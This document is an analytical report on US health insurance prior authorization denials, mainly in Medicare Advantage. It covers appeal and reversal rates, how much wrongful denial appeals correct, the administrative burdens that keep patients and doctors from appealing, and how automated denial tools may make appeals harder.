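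CMS does not collect these figures by type of care, but the inspector general of the US health department examined nursing home admissions after a hospital stay in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. The American Hospital Association reports that plans overturned 36% of long-term care hospital denials and 43% of inpatient rehabilitation denials after appeals. A patient deciding whether to appeal would learn more from those numbers than from the 80.7% average.

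### Why the 2025 figures look lower

A 2024 federal rule from CMS requires many insurers to publish prior authorization figures on their websites every year. It covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid (public insurance, mainly for people with low incomes) and the individual plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers had to post their first figures, for 2025, by March 31, 2026.

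KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest insurers reversed, on average, 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% in marketplace plans. The inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage plans reverse a larger share because an independent reviewer automatically checks the denials they uphold.

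The Medicare Advantage reversal rates for 2024 (80.7%) and 2025 (67%) aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. The 2025 figure covers only standard requests, because insurers don't have to publish appeal results for urgent ones. It also covers only six insurers, which together have 69% of Medicare Advantage members. Under CMS guidance, insurers are supposed to combine all levels of appeal, including outside review, whereas the 2024 figure covers only the plan's own reconsideration. CMS appears to have added that guidance in early 2026, so some insurers may not have followed it.

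KFF also had to calculate the average reversal rate differently in the two years. For 2024 it could add up every appeal and every reversal. For 2025 it had mostly percentages, which it weighted by the number of members. Suppose two plans have the same number of members, and one reverses 90% of its 900 appeals while the other reverses 40% of its 100. Adding up the appeals gives a reversal rate of 85%, but averaging the two plans gives 65%. The 20-point gap in this invented example is larger than the gap between KFF's 2024 and 2025 averages.

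KFF had to use percentages because the rule requires insurers to publish the percentage of requests they approved after appeal, but not the number of appeals they received. Readers therefore can't tell how rarely people appeal. An insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

The missing counts also make other figures hard to check. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026) found that UnitedHealthcare's website gave an approval rate of 95% for its Medicare Advantage plans. Four months later, KFF's average for the company was a 17% refusal rate for standard requests and a lower rate for urgent ones. Different weighting might explain much of the gap, but an outsider would need the number of requests to find out.

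CMS has started to address this. In its July 2026 template, it says it expects insurers to include the counts, and a proposed rule would require them to. Medicare Advantage plans already send CMS their counts under an older requirement, and KFF used those to calculate the 11.5%. No comparable national source exists yet for prior authorization in marketplace plans.

### Appeals in other kinds of insurance

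The table compares Medicare Advantage with three other systems. Each row counts something slightly different.

| System and period | What people appealed | Denials | Appeal rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Refusals to approve care in advance | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | Refusals to approve care in advance | 72,029 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
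| HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 | Refusals to pay in-network bills after care | About 85 million | About 0.3% | About 34% |
| New York external appeals, 2019–2025 | Denials the insurer had already upheld | Unknown | Unknown | 46.7% |

Traditional Medicare required prior authorization for only a few services in 2022. KFF found that patients and providers appealed 19.6% of denials for non-emergency ambulance trips and won about a quarter of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5% of denials for medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs and artificial legs, but won 63.9% of those appeals. So a low appeal rate doesn't mean that the denials were sound, though it's possible that only people with very strong cases appealed over equipment.

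Marketplace members appealed at least 262,982 of about 85 million denied in-network claims in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The count is a minimum because CMS hides any number below 10. In 2023, members appealed 376,508 of 86 million, according to corrected figures in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (Lo, Long and colleagues, 2025). The reversal rate also fell, from 44% to about 34%. Some of the change may come from insurers entering and leaving the marketplace, since only returning insurers have to report.

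An appeal rate of 0.3% is less alarming than it looks next to 11.5%, because many of these denials have little to do with whether a patient needed care. Insurers gave administrative reasons, such as a duplicate bill or missing information, for 25% of the denials and medical necessity for only 5%. A patient has no reason to appeal the refusal of a duplicate bill. Insurers attributed another 36% to "other" reasons, which could include almost anything.

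Marketplace members who lose an appeal to their insurer can often get an independent review, but only if they request it. KFF found at least 5,881 requests in 2024, about 4% of the appeals that insurers rejected, or roughly one for every 14,000 denied claims.

New York publishes unusually detailed records of these independent reviews. Joseph Dov Bruch of the University of Chicago and colleagues studied 51,394 cases that closed between May 2019 and December 2025. Reviewers overturned 46.7% of the denials, including 78.4% of those for home healthcare and 45.1% of those for cancer care, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that the rate ranged from about 36% to 85% across insurers.

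The New York reversal rate rose from 38% in 2019 to 52.5% in 2025. MHANYS, a New York mental health association, also reports that the number of appeals rose from 4,128 to 9,805. The data start on May 31, 2019, so the 2019 count appears to cover only seven months. A full year at the same pace would have brought about 7,000 appeals, so growth was probably closer to 40% than to the 138% calculated from the raw counts.

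New York's reviewers overturned nearly half of the denials they reviewed, while Medicare Advantage's independent reviewer overturned about 4% in 2021. But the Medicare reviewer receives every denial that a plan upholds, including hopeless cases, while New York's reviewers see only those that someone pursued through an earlier appeal. Bruch also pointed out that patients may send reviewers information that the insurer never had. In that case, the insurer's decision could have been reasonable given the information it had.

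The New York data don't include all the denials in the state, so they don't cover the people who stopped earlier and can't be used to calculate an appeal rate.

### Why surveys find more appeals than insurers record

Surveys find much higher appeal rates than insurers' records, which show a rate well under one in a hundred for marketplace plans. In a 2023 KFF survey, one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year said they had filed a formal appeal. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, found an even higher share among people who had been refused coverage.

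Much of the difference arises because surveys count people and insurers' records count claims. Someone who is seriously ill can receive many denials in a year and appeal only the most expensive. Suppose 100 people have ten denied claims each, and ten of those people appeal one claim each. A survey would show that 10% of them appealed, while the insurer's records would show 10 appeals out of 1,000 denials, or 1%.

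People also use the word "appeal" loosely. A patient who persuades an insurer by phone to pay has challenged the denial, but the insurer may not log the call as an appeal. The same is true when a patient's doctor argues the case with a doctor at the insurance company. Surveys about whether people "challenged" a decision will count more of these conversations than surveys about formal appeals.

If an insurer rejects a claim because of an error such as a misspelled name, then pays once the doctor's office corrects and resubmits it, the marketplace data include neither a denial nor an appeal, though the patient may well remember both. But if the office files a new claim instead, the original stays in the data as a denial that nobody appealed, even though the insurer has paid. Lo and colleagues report that 6% of in-network marketplace claims needed resubmission in 2023, which would be about 26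 million claims.

Memory probably widens the gap. People are more likely to remember a denial they fought for weeks than one for $40, and they may never hear about a duplicate bill that their insurer rejected. This raises the share who say they appealed. Appeals filed by doctors can lower that share, because patients may forget, or not realise, that the doctor's office appealed for them.

Both kinds of number are correct, but they measure different things. Insurers' records are better for counting how many denials are reconsidered, and surveys are better for estimating how many people ever try to have one reconsidered. Connecting the two would require following individual patients through their denials, phone calls, resubmissions and appeals, and the federal data contain only totals.

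## What do reversed denials say about the ones nobody appealed?

Medicare Advantage plans reversed 80.7% of the denials that people appealed in 2024. If the same share of the 3.6 million unappealed denials was wrong, about 2.9 million mistakes went uncorrected. If only 13% were wrong, about 470,000 did. Appeal statistics can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because they cover only the denials that people challenged.

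Across all plans and contractors, people appealed only 18% of nursing home denials. The other 82% may have been quite different, so the reversal rate for appealed denials may not apply to them. Plans reversed 97% of the appealed nursing home denials that naviHealth had issued. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, by LeadingAge, which represents providers of care for older people, treats that figure as a measure of how often naviHealth's software gets decisions wrong. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit used similar reasoning to allege a 90% error rate.

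### People choose which denials to appeal

Suppose a plan issues 1,000 denials, of which 200 are wrong, and doctors can usually tell which ones. The doctors appeal 93 of the wrong denials and 22 of the sound ones, and the plan reverses only the 93 wrong ones. The reversal rate is 81%, about the same as the real rate, although only a fifth of the denials were wrong.

Doctors' offices have good reason to appeal mainly the denials they expect to win, because each appeal takes staff time. A clerk who has handled hundreds of denials probably learns which ones the plan tends to reverse. A patient whose doctor admits that the request was a long shot may well decide not to appeal.

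People also fail to appeal for reasons unrelated to the merits of their case. They may be too ill, or the doctor's office may be too busy. In Connole (2026), *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*, the health policy researcher Miranda Yaver points out that older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal. If reasons like these account for most unappealed denials, those denials should look much like the appealed ones.

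The evidence on selection is mixed. The table shows June 2024 figures from 19 large insurers, which KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports from HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at the US health department. The last column is the appeal rate multiplied by the reversal rate.

| Care requested | Requests denied | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Share of all denials reversed on appeal |
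|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Nursing home | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Where people appealed more often, they won less often, which is what we would expect if they appealed their strongest cases first. Appeals overturned a fairly similar share of all denials for each kind of care, even though 95% of appeals succeeded for one kind and 36% for another.

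Nationally, the reversal rate stayed above 80% even as the appeal rate rose after 2019, which suggests that people had not already been appealing the strongest cases in 2019. If they had, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the reversal rate should have fallen. But plans were also denying a larger share of requests by 2024, so there may have been more strong cases to appeal.

Patients' choices can't easily explain all the variation between insurers either. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that reversal rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. Insurers probably differ in how carefully they make the first decision, how readily they reverse denials on appeal, or both.

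### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A plan can reverse a denial that was correct when issued. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018) gives the example of a plan that covers out-of-network care only with a referral from an in-network doctor. The plan denies a request that arrives without the referral, then approves it when the doctor appeals and attaches the referral.

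That report covered 2014 to 2016, when patients and providers appealed about 1% of denials and plans reversed 75% of the denials they reconsidered. Of the reversals, 82% concerned payment for care patients had already received, so the figures aren't comparable with those for 2024. HHS OIG said the reversals raised concerns, but it had not reviewed medical records and did not treat every reversal as an error.

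An insurer can be at fault even when it denies a request because a document is missing. When CMS audited 140 Medicare Advantage contracts in 2015, it cited 79 for inappropriate denials. In 67 of the 79, the insurer had not made a proper effort to get missing information from the doctor or patient before deciding. In 58, it had made the wrong clinical decision on the information it had, and many contracts had both problems. These are counts of contracts, and CMS does not calculate what share of the denials it examines are wrong.

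Yaver mentions two other innocent explanations for a reversal: someone corrected a billing code, or the patient's condition changed after the denial. KFF suggests that insurers may also reverse denials tactically, to protect their plans' star ratings, which affect the bonuses that Medicare pays. A plan's rating suffers if the insurer upholds its denial and the independent reviewer disagrees. An insurer that expects few appeals might find it cheaper to give in to the people who make them.

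### How to calculate reach

Three quantities determine what share of wrong denials appeals correct. Let *a* be the appeal rate, *r* the reversal rate and *u* the share of unappealed denials that a review would reverse. Appeals then correct *ar* of all denials, and (1 − *a*)*u* are wrong but remain in place, so:

reach = *ar* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*)

The formula assumes that every reversal corrects a wrong denial and that every denial a plan upholds was right. Neither is strictly true.

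In 2024, out of every 1,000 denials, people appealed 115 (*a* = 0.115) and plans reversed 93 of those (*r* = 0.807). Nobody appealed the other 885, and the reach of appeals depends on how many of those denials were wrong.

| Assumed value of *u* | Wrong denials that nobody appealed, per 1,000 denials | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 80.7% (the same as *r*) | 714 | 11.5% |
| 50% | 443 | 17% |
| 25% | 221 | 30% |
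| 13% | 115 | 45% |
| 5% | 44 | 68% |

If *u* equals *r*, the two cancel and reach equals the appeal rate. So anyone who takes 80.7% as the error rate for all denials must also accept that appeals correct only about one mistake in nine. If *u* is 13%, plans make far fewer mistakes and appeals correct nearly half of them.

Appeals reversed 9% of all denials in 2024, so reviewing every denial would have reversed at least that share. Without evidence about *u*, reach could be anywhere from 9.5%, if every unappealed denial was wrong, to 100%, if none was.

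### What reviewers found in a random sample

The best evidence on *u* comes from HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), because the office chose denials at random, whether or not anyone had appealed them. It sampled 250 prior authorization denials issued by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers from June 1 to 7, 2019, and dropped three that did not qualify. To limit paperwork for the insurers with the most denials, it sampled proportionally fewer of their cases and weighted the results to correct for this.

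Coding experts checked every file against the rules the insurer had cited. If a case depended on whether the patient needed the care, a physician also read the records. Physicians read 162 of the 430 files in the whole audit, which also covered refused payments. One physician could conclude that the care was unnecessary, but finding it necessary required agreement from a panel of three. This made it harder to find a denial wrong than to uphold it, so the audit may have missed some errors.

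The audit estimated that 13.3% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval, 8.9% to 19.3%). For example, one insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's rule on walkers has no such limit, and the physicians judged the patient could not walk safely with only a cane.

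Even the top of that interval is far below 80.7%. Judged on the files the insurers supplied, most of these denials were sound.

The sample included denials that insurers later reversed. HHS OIG collected the files in September 2019, three months after the denials, and recorded what had happened since. So 13.3% is the share of all denials that were wrong, which is not quite the same as *u*. The audit therefore also contains a rough direct measurement of reach.

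Scaling up the audit's results to the 12,273 eligible denials that the 15 insurers issued that week gives an estimated 1,631 wrong denials, of which insurers had reversed an estimated 343 within three months, a reach of 21%. The estimate is imprecise because the sample contained few such cases. With the number of wrong denials held fixed, the confidence interval for the reversed ones alone gives a reach of about 11% to 43%.

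The 343 reversed denials include a few errors that insurers corrected without an appeal. They exclude reversals after September and denials that insurers reversed only after HHS OIG asked for the file. In one of those denials, the insurer had refused a Botox treatment for incontinence because it said records were missing, though it already had them.

Insurers reversed every wrong denial in the sample that somebody appealed, so the wrong prior authorization denials that remained were ones nobody had appealed. If people appealed 7.5% of that week's denials, the national rate for 2019, about 11% of the unappealed denials were wrong, close to the 13% in the table.

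For refused payments, the audit found that 18% of denials were wrong and that insurers reversed about 35% of those errors within three months. Doctors and hospitals were seeking payment for work they had already done, which may be why insurers corrected more of the errors, although the samples are too small to be sure.

### Why the audit's 21% is lower than the formula's 45%

Part of the gap between 21% and 45% may be real improvement, since people appealed a larger share of denials in 2024 than in 2019. But the two figures are also based on different standards for what counts as a wrong denial.

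In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of denials and plans reversed more than 80% of the denials appealed, so plans reversed at least 6% of all denials. The auditors found that only 2.8% of denials were both wrong and later reversed. So perhaps half of all reversals involved denials the auditors would have considered sound on the original file. This estimate is rough, because it compares a national figure for a whole year with one week at 15 insurers, and some appeals take longer than three months.

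The 45% figure counts every reversal as a correction, including those that depended on a new document, but counts an unappealed denial as wrong only if the existing file already justified the care. If a doctor's office forgot to attach a test result and never appealed, the audit would have classed the denial as correct, even though an appeal with the result attached would probably have succeeded.

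Reach is lower if "wrong" means the same thing for appealed and unappealed denials. If it means wrong based on the documents on file, and only half of the 2024 reversals corrected that kind of error, reach at a *u* of 13% falls from 45% to 29%. If it means that an appeal with full documents would succeed, *u* is probably higher than 13%, which also puts reach below 45%. How much higher *u* would be is unknown because nobody appears to have collected the missing documents for a random sample of unappealed denials.

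### What the insurers' reading requires

AHIP, the main trade association for US health insurers, responded to the 2022 audit by noting that plans had approved 95% of prior authorization requests in 2018. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports that AHIP also stressed that the auditors had faulted only 33 of 247 denials, and attributed many of those to unclear government guidance.

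If plans refuse 5% of requests and 13% of those refusals are wrong, they wrongly refuse about one request in 150. That rate is relevant to whether plans usually decide correctly, but not to how many of the people they wrongly refuse ever get the decision changed.

The point about guidance is also partly right. Insurers often refused care under their own criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before an MRI, and in several cases HHS OIG could not tell whether CMS would have allowed this. For those cases, the audit shows that traditional Medicare would probably have covered the care, which matters most to the patient, but it does not show that the insurer broke a rule.

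AHIP made a different argument in 2026 about the 95% reversal rate for nursing home denials. Connole reports that AHIP said HHS OIG had not separated administrative denials from medical ones, and that doctors' offices often supply missing information on appeal. This would excuse most of the reversals only if insurers usually lacked information they needed and could not have obtained it by asking.

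Some reversals fit that description, but new documents don't prove that the first decision was sound. In one case from the 2022 audit, an insurer refused a CT scan for a patient with endometrial cancer. The doctor's office sent more information, appealed and won, five weeks after the original request. The physicians who reviewed the case for HHS OIG found that the original request had contained enough to justify the scan, yet AHIP could count the reversal as a case of missing information.

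Insurers have the files that would show how often this happens. Yaver proposes requiring them to give a reason for every reversal. Those reasons would distinguish reversals that corrected mistakes from those prompted by late paperwork, but would reveal nothing about denials that nobody appealed.

LeadingAge's reading instead depends on unappealed denials being wrong about as often as appealed ones. The 2022 audit is strong evidence against that for prior authorization as a whole, but nursing home denials could be wrong more often than average. Appeals alone reversed 17% of them in June 2024, while the audit found 13% of all denials to be wrong, although the appeals used a looser standard.

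Insurers also object that the figures are old. The Better Medicare Alliance, which advocates for Medicare Advantage, told MedCity News that plans had eliminated more than 15% of their prior authorizations in the program since 2024 (*OIG*, 2026). That should reduce the number of denials, but it would hardly change the share that are wrong if plans mostly dropped requirements for care they nearly always approved.

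A change in the rules may matter more. According to KFF, a CMS rule that applies to coverage from 2024 bars Medicare Advantage plans from using prior authorization to make coverage more restrictive than in traditional Medicare. This addresses one of the main causes of wrong denials in the 2019 sample. But plans refused 7.7% of requests in 2024, up from 5% in 2018, and some of the extra denials may be mistakes. The share of denials that are wrong could therefore have risen or fallen.

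### The study that would settle it

Appeals in Medicare Advantage probably reach fewer than half of wrongful denials. The only direct measurement, from a single week in 2019, is 21%. The figure could be as low as one in nine only if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. No comparable estimate exists for denials that involved AI, because the audit did not separate them from other denials.

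Insurers' own reviews have not filled the gap. In November 2026, UnitedHealth published a review of how its insurance arm develops the medical policies it uses to approve or deny care. According to Pifer Parduhn (2026), *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, the review did not evaluate how the company applies those policies to patients.

HHS OIG has announced a study that comes closer. It will examine how often selected insurers deny nursing home, rehabilitation and long-term hospital care, how often people appeal those denials and how often they succeed. It will also review medical records for a sample of cases. If the sample includes enough unappealed denials, the study could estimate *u* for these kinds of care, though not for scans, surgery or equipment.

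A study of the whole program would draw a random sample of recent unappealed denials, and physicians would review each one twice without knowing what the insurer had decided. They would first use only the file the insurer had, to judge whether the denial was a mistake at the time. They would then add any records the patient's doctors could supply, to judge whether an appeal would have worked. The same physicians should also review a sample of appealed denials, to check how many reversals corrected real errors.

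If the true value of *u* were 13%, a sample of only about 480 unappealed denials would be enough to estimate it to within three percentage points. Combined with the 2024 appeal figures, that estimate would place reach between 40% and 51%, assuming every reversal corrected a real error. Separate estimates for each insurer, or for denials with and without AI, would need a sample of roughly the same size for each group.

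## Why do most people never appeal?

Some patients don't appeal because they accept the denial or have found another way to get the care. Others think the insurer is wrong but don't know they can challenge the denial, can't manage the work of appealing, or expect to lose. Much of what holds this second group back is administrative burden, a concept researchers developed to explain why so many people never claim public benefits they are legally entitled to.

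### What one denial letter costs the patient

In *Administrative Burden*, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) divide the burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs. They wrote about government programs, but patients face the same burdens when they deal with private insurers. *Characterizing and Addressing the Financial, Time, and Administrative Burdens of Cancer*, for example, counts working out what insurance covers as a learning cost and disputing a bill as a compliance cost.

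Suppose a 74-year-old woman with back pain gets a letter from her Medicare Advantage plan. The plan has refused to cover the MRI her doctor ordered because it considers the scan "not medically necessary".

Her learning costs begin with that phrase. The plan may have wanted her to try physical therapy first, or the doctor's office may have typed the wrong code. She also has to find out that she can appeal, that she has 65 days, and that the appeal goes to the plan, not to Medicare or her doctor. Asking for help doesn't always settle these questions. In the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, a focus group participant named Nathan, whose wife had cancer, spent months disputing their insurer's refusal to pay for genetic testing. He said he asked eight people the same question and got eight different answers.

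Compliance costs are the time, effort and money a patient spends on meeting her health plan's demands. She has to write the appeal, ask her doctor for a supporting note and perhaps get records from a physical therapy clinic, all before the deadline. Sally, a focus group participant, disputed a bill for a breast ultrasound. Staff kept passing her from one person to another, and she waited two or three days for anyone to return her voicemails.

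The psychological burdens of appealing include stress, stigma and a sense of losing control. Stigma probably matters less here than in welfare programs, because few people look down on Medicare members. Among privately insured adults whose household had a prior authorization denial, 63% told the Commonwealth Fund that the denial caused worry or anxiety, and an appeal can prolong that worry by weeks. Health Affairs' *How Administrative Burdens Can Harm Health* (2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which paperwork and confusing directions raised people's heart rates.

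None of these burdens looks large to the person who designs the form, but they can have large effects. Moynihan and colleagues explain this with findings from behavioral economics. People give a nuisance today more weight than a benefit next month, and they tend to stay with whatever happens if they do nothing, which after a denial means the denial stands.

A reminder can be enough to get people to claim a benefit. When the US tax agency sent reminders to people who appeared to qualify for a tax credit for low-paid workers but had not claimed it, claims among them rose by 41%. Simple reminders worked better than complicated ones. The reminders didn't make the credit more valuable, so a lack of interest in the money can't explain why many of these people hadn't claimed it.

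Institutions also choose how much of the work to leave to the individual. Moynihan and colleagues argue that politicians who dislike a program can shrink it by adding paperwork, which attracts less attention than cutting benefits. They found that the burden of getting Medicaid in Wisconsin changed under three successive governors in line with each one's political philosophy. John, whose insurer refused to cover physical therapy after his shoulder surgery, suspected insurers of something similar. He told a Commonwealth Fund focus group that they seem to deny first and see "whether or not you'll actually fight them on it."

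### How a grievance becomes an appeal

William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat, who studied how legal disputes begin, described in 1980 three stages a person must go through before filing a complaint. The person first recognises that something has harmed them (naming), then holds someone responsible (blaming), and finally asks that party for a remedy (claiming). Many grievances end before the last stage, so courts and complaints offices never see them.

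The woman with back pain may read her letter as information about what her plan covers and never suspect a mistake. If she does suspect one, she may blame her doctor's office for sending the wrong paperwork and complain to the office instead of the insurer.

Nearly nine in ten people who reported a denial told the Commonwealth Fund that they held their insurer responsible, so failure to blame the insurer doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to appealing for this group. But the survey question was about refusals of care that a doctor had recommended, so it probably missed people who never saw their letter as a denial.

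Many people try to resolve a problem without filing a formal appeal. *Consumer Survey Highlights Problems with Denied Health Insurance Claims* (Pollitz, Pestaina and colleagues, 2023) reports on insured adults who said their insurer had not paid for care they thought was covered. About 84% had done something about their biggest insurance problem of the past year, such as calling the insurer or asking a doctor or relative for help, but only 15% had filed a formal appeal.

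Calling the insurer is a sensible first step and sometimes works, but callers may give up too soon if they take one employee's "no" as the insurer's final answer. Of people with a denied claim, 29% said they had resolved their biggest insurance problem satisfactorily, compared with 59% of people who had other insurance problems but no denied claim.

### Knowing about a right is not enough to use it

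In a 2017 report whose title roughly means "knowing is not yet doing", the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy argued that Dutch policy expected too much of people's capacity to act. People need this capacity to make a plan, get started, keep going and cope with setbacks. The council distinguished it from the capacity to think, which people need to understand a letter. Clever, well-educated people can also have too little capacity to act, especially during an illness, a divorce or a financial crisis.

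Explaining appeal rights more clearly would help patients who don't know they can appeal, but it would do little for a patient who understands her rights and has still left the letter unanswered for two months.

Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues (2019) offer a psychological explanation in *Human Capital and Administrative Burden*. Planning ahead and staying on task depend on mental abilities called executive functions. People with weak executive functions miss more deadlines, make more errors on forms and catch fewer of those errors. Poverty, poor health and old age can all weaken these abilities and also make people more likely to need help from the state, which Christensen and colleagues call a catch-22. Their argument combines findings from psychology and public administration, and they did not follow people through real appeals.

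Insurance data fit the first half of the catch-22. *Those with chronic disease on employer-sponsored health plans report frequent denials* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) cites KFF survey data on employer health plans, in which 49% of people with three or more chronic conditions said their plan had denied or delayed care, compared with 16% of people with no chronic condition. People who are ill request more care, so they would get more denials even if plans treated everyone alike. But they still have more denials to appeal and less energy for each appeal.

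### The reasons patients give

The Commonwealth Fund surveyed 4,589 privately insured adults aged 19 to 64 between July and October 2025. One in five said an insurer had refused to cover care that a doctor recommended for them or a family member in the past year, and about half of those had appealed. That appeal rate is far higher than the rates in insurers' records, partly because insurers count claims rather than people.

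AJMC's *How Often Do Health Insurers Deny Doctor-Recommended Care?* (2026) reports why people had not appealed a prior authorization denial. Of these people, 43% doubted that an appeal would make a difference, 34% weren't sure they had the right to appeal, and 32% didn't know whom to contact. The share who weren't sure they had the right was higher, at 56%, when the insurer had refused to pay for care already received, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Commonwealth Fund*.

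Learning costs therefore account for two of the three main reasons. People who doubted that a challenge would work also had some reason to. Among people who did challenge a prior authorization denial, 30% got the recommended care approved, 25% got approval for something else, and a third were refused again.

Stress and exhaustion don't appear among these reasons, but people may find it easier to tell an interviewer that an appeal was pointless than that they couldn't face it. The focus groups gave participants more room to explain. Oscar, a man in his thirties, was busy and afraid that the bill might hurt his credit record, so he paid for lab tests that his insurer had refused to cover. Other participants said that while they waited for the insurer to decide, their doctor or hospital had threatened to send the bill to debt collectors.

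The survey excludes everyone aged 65 and over, so it can't show why most Medicare Advantage members don't appeal. Its response rates were also low, ranging from 14.4% in the home-address sample down to 1.5% in the prepaid-phone sample. The Commonwealth Fund weighted the answers to match the population, but weighting can't fully correct the results if people who give up on appeals are also less likely to answer surveys.

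Official notices don't seem to teach most people that they can appeal. KFF found in 2023 that 60% of insured adults did not know they had a legal right to appeal. Among those who had had a claim denied, 69% did not know. That figure may be higher because people who find insurance confusing are more likely to have claims denied, but it should have been much lower if notices taught most recipients about their rights. Private insurers' denial notices must also include contact details for a state program that helps with appeals, if the state has one, but only 3% of people with insurance problems had contacted such a program.

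People can also be wrong to doubt that they would win. Miranda Yaver surveyed 1,340 US adults and conducted 110 interviews for *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024). People who underestimated how often patients win were less likely to appeal their own denials. Correcting their estimates might not have led them to appeal, though, since people with weak cases may also assume that others lose.

A survey about medical bills found a similar pattern. *Disparate Patient Advocacy When Facing Unaffordable and Problematic Medical Bills* reports that 86.1% of people who had received a bill they disputed or couldn't afford, and had not contacted the billing office, thought contacting it would make no difference. Most of those who did contact it got a correction, some financial relief or at least a better understanding of the bill, though understanding a bill helps less than having it reduced. They may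 also have had better grounds for complaint than the people who didn't make contact.

The most dramatic result comes from the newest patient survey, which also has the weakest method. *Are patients giving up on prior authorization denials they could win?* (Shryock, 2026) reports that 62% of people who faced a delay, denial or medication restriction gave up on care. Penguin Ai, which sells prior authorization software, commissioned the survey of 500 adults in November 2026 and did not explain how it recruited them. "Gave up on care" may also cover quite different decisions, since 48% of all respondents said they had given up on care but only 21% said they had skipped it entirely.

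The survey's figures on appeals are more encouraging. Among respondents, 44% had appealed. Of those, 47% won, 24% lost, 20% were still waiting and 8% gave up partway through. About two in three decided appeals succeeded.

### Why doctors don't appeal either

Patients often let their doctor's office decide whether to appeal. In December 2025, the American Medical Association, a doctors' organisation that campaigns against excessive prior authorization, surveyed 1,000 practising physicians. Asked why they don't appeal, 59% said they didn't expect an appeal to work, based on past experience, 52% said they had too few staff, and 49% said the patient couldn't wait, according to Medical Economics' *Prior auth reform* (2026).

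Doctors were also pessimistic about appeals in earlier AMA surveys. In the previous one, 67% doubted that an appeal would succeed. Henry (2024) reported in *Over 80% of prior auth appeals succeed. Why aren’t there more?* that 62% doubted it in the survey before that, and only 18% said they always appealed.

These doubts are puzzling, given how often Medicare Advantage plans reverse denials on appeal. One explanation is that doctors also deal with other kinds of insurance, some of which have much lower reversal rates. Another is that doctors were thinking of the cases they hadn't appealed, which they had already judged to be weak. In that case, part of the 59% reflects sensible choices about which denials to appeal rather than defeatism. Doctors also distrust the insurers' representatives who hear their arguments. Among doctors who had discussed a denial with a representative, only 16% said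 that the representative often or always had suitable qualifications.

The shortage of staff time is easier to understand. The average physician in the AMA survey completed 40 prior authorization requests a week, which took the physician and staff 13 hours, or about 20 minutes per request, not counting appeals. Henry reports in *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises* that they most often completed requests for medical services by phone.

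An appeal may not pay for itself. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which appealing cost roughly half of the revenue that insurers had denied, so a doctor's office would need a better than even chance of winning to come out ahead. When a doctor orders a scan from a separate imaging center, the doctor's office may have no revenue at stake, yet it does the work of an appeal that benefits the patient and the imaging center.

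Some doctors say they don't appeal because the patient can't wait. Some of them will instead prescribe a second-choice treatment that the insurer covers without argument. The denial then stands, though the doctor may still think it was wrong.

### What automation adds

Nobody has measured whether people appeal AI-assisted denials less often than others. There are good reasons to expect automation to make appealing harder, but so far these are only arguments about how the systems work.

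An automated decision can be harder to check than a person's. If a nurse decides that a patient can walk well enough to go home, the patient's daughter can point out that he fell on Tuesday. If the decision rests on a prediction from thousands of other patients, she would need to know which patients the software used and how he differs from them. Families don't have that information, and in the nH Predict lawsuit even the plaintiffs' lawyers failed to get the underlying data.

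People may also have no official to talk to. A clerk who hears that a form has the wrong date of birth can correct it during the call, but a code-matching program gives the person no way to report the error. Christensen and colleagues note that officials often want to help people who are struggling, but that they can also mistake a missed deadline for laziness and treat the person more harshly, so some people may do better with software.

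Errors can spread when organisations copy each other's data. Suppose a population register lists the wrong person at someone's address, and the tax office, a benefits agency and a health insurer all import the record. The person who lives there has to work out where the error started and then persuade each organisation to correct its copy. If one of them misses the correction, the error may return with the next data transfer.

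The person who has to get an administrative error corrected usually didn't make it. Arjan Widlak and Rik Peeters, who study Dutch public administration, call this work the burden of correction. They argue that information technology makes it heavier, because one mistake can have consequences at many agencies while none of them is responsible for the whole problem. *That's where the hunt for the correction begins* (Holler, Tarshish and Kaplan, 2024) also treats administrative errors as a source of burden.

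Software also lets an institution make decisions much faster than people can appeal them. With PxDx, Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours denying more than 300,000 claims. If 5% of those patients had appealed, as Cigna expected, and each had spent just one hour on it, their appeals would have taken 15,000 hours.

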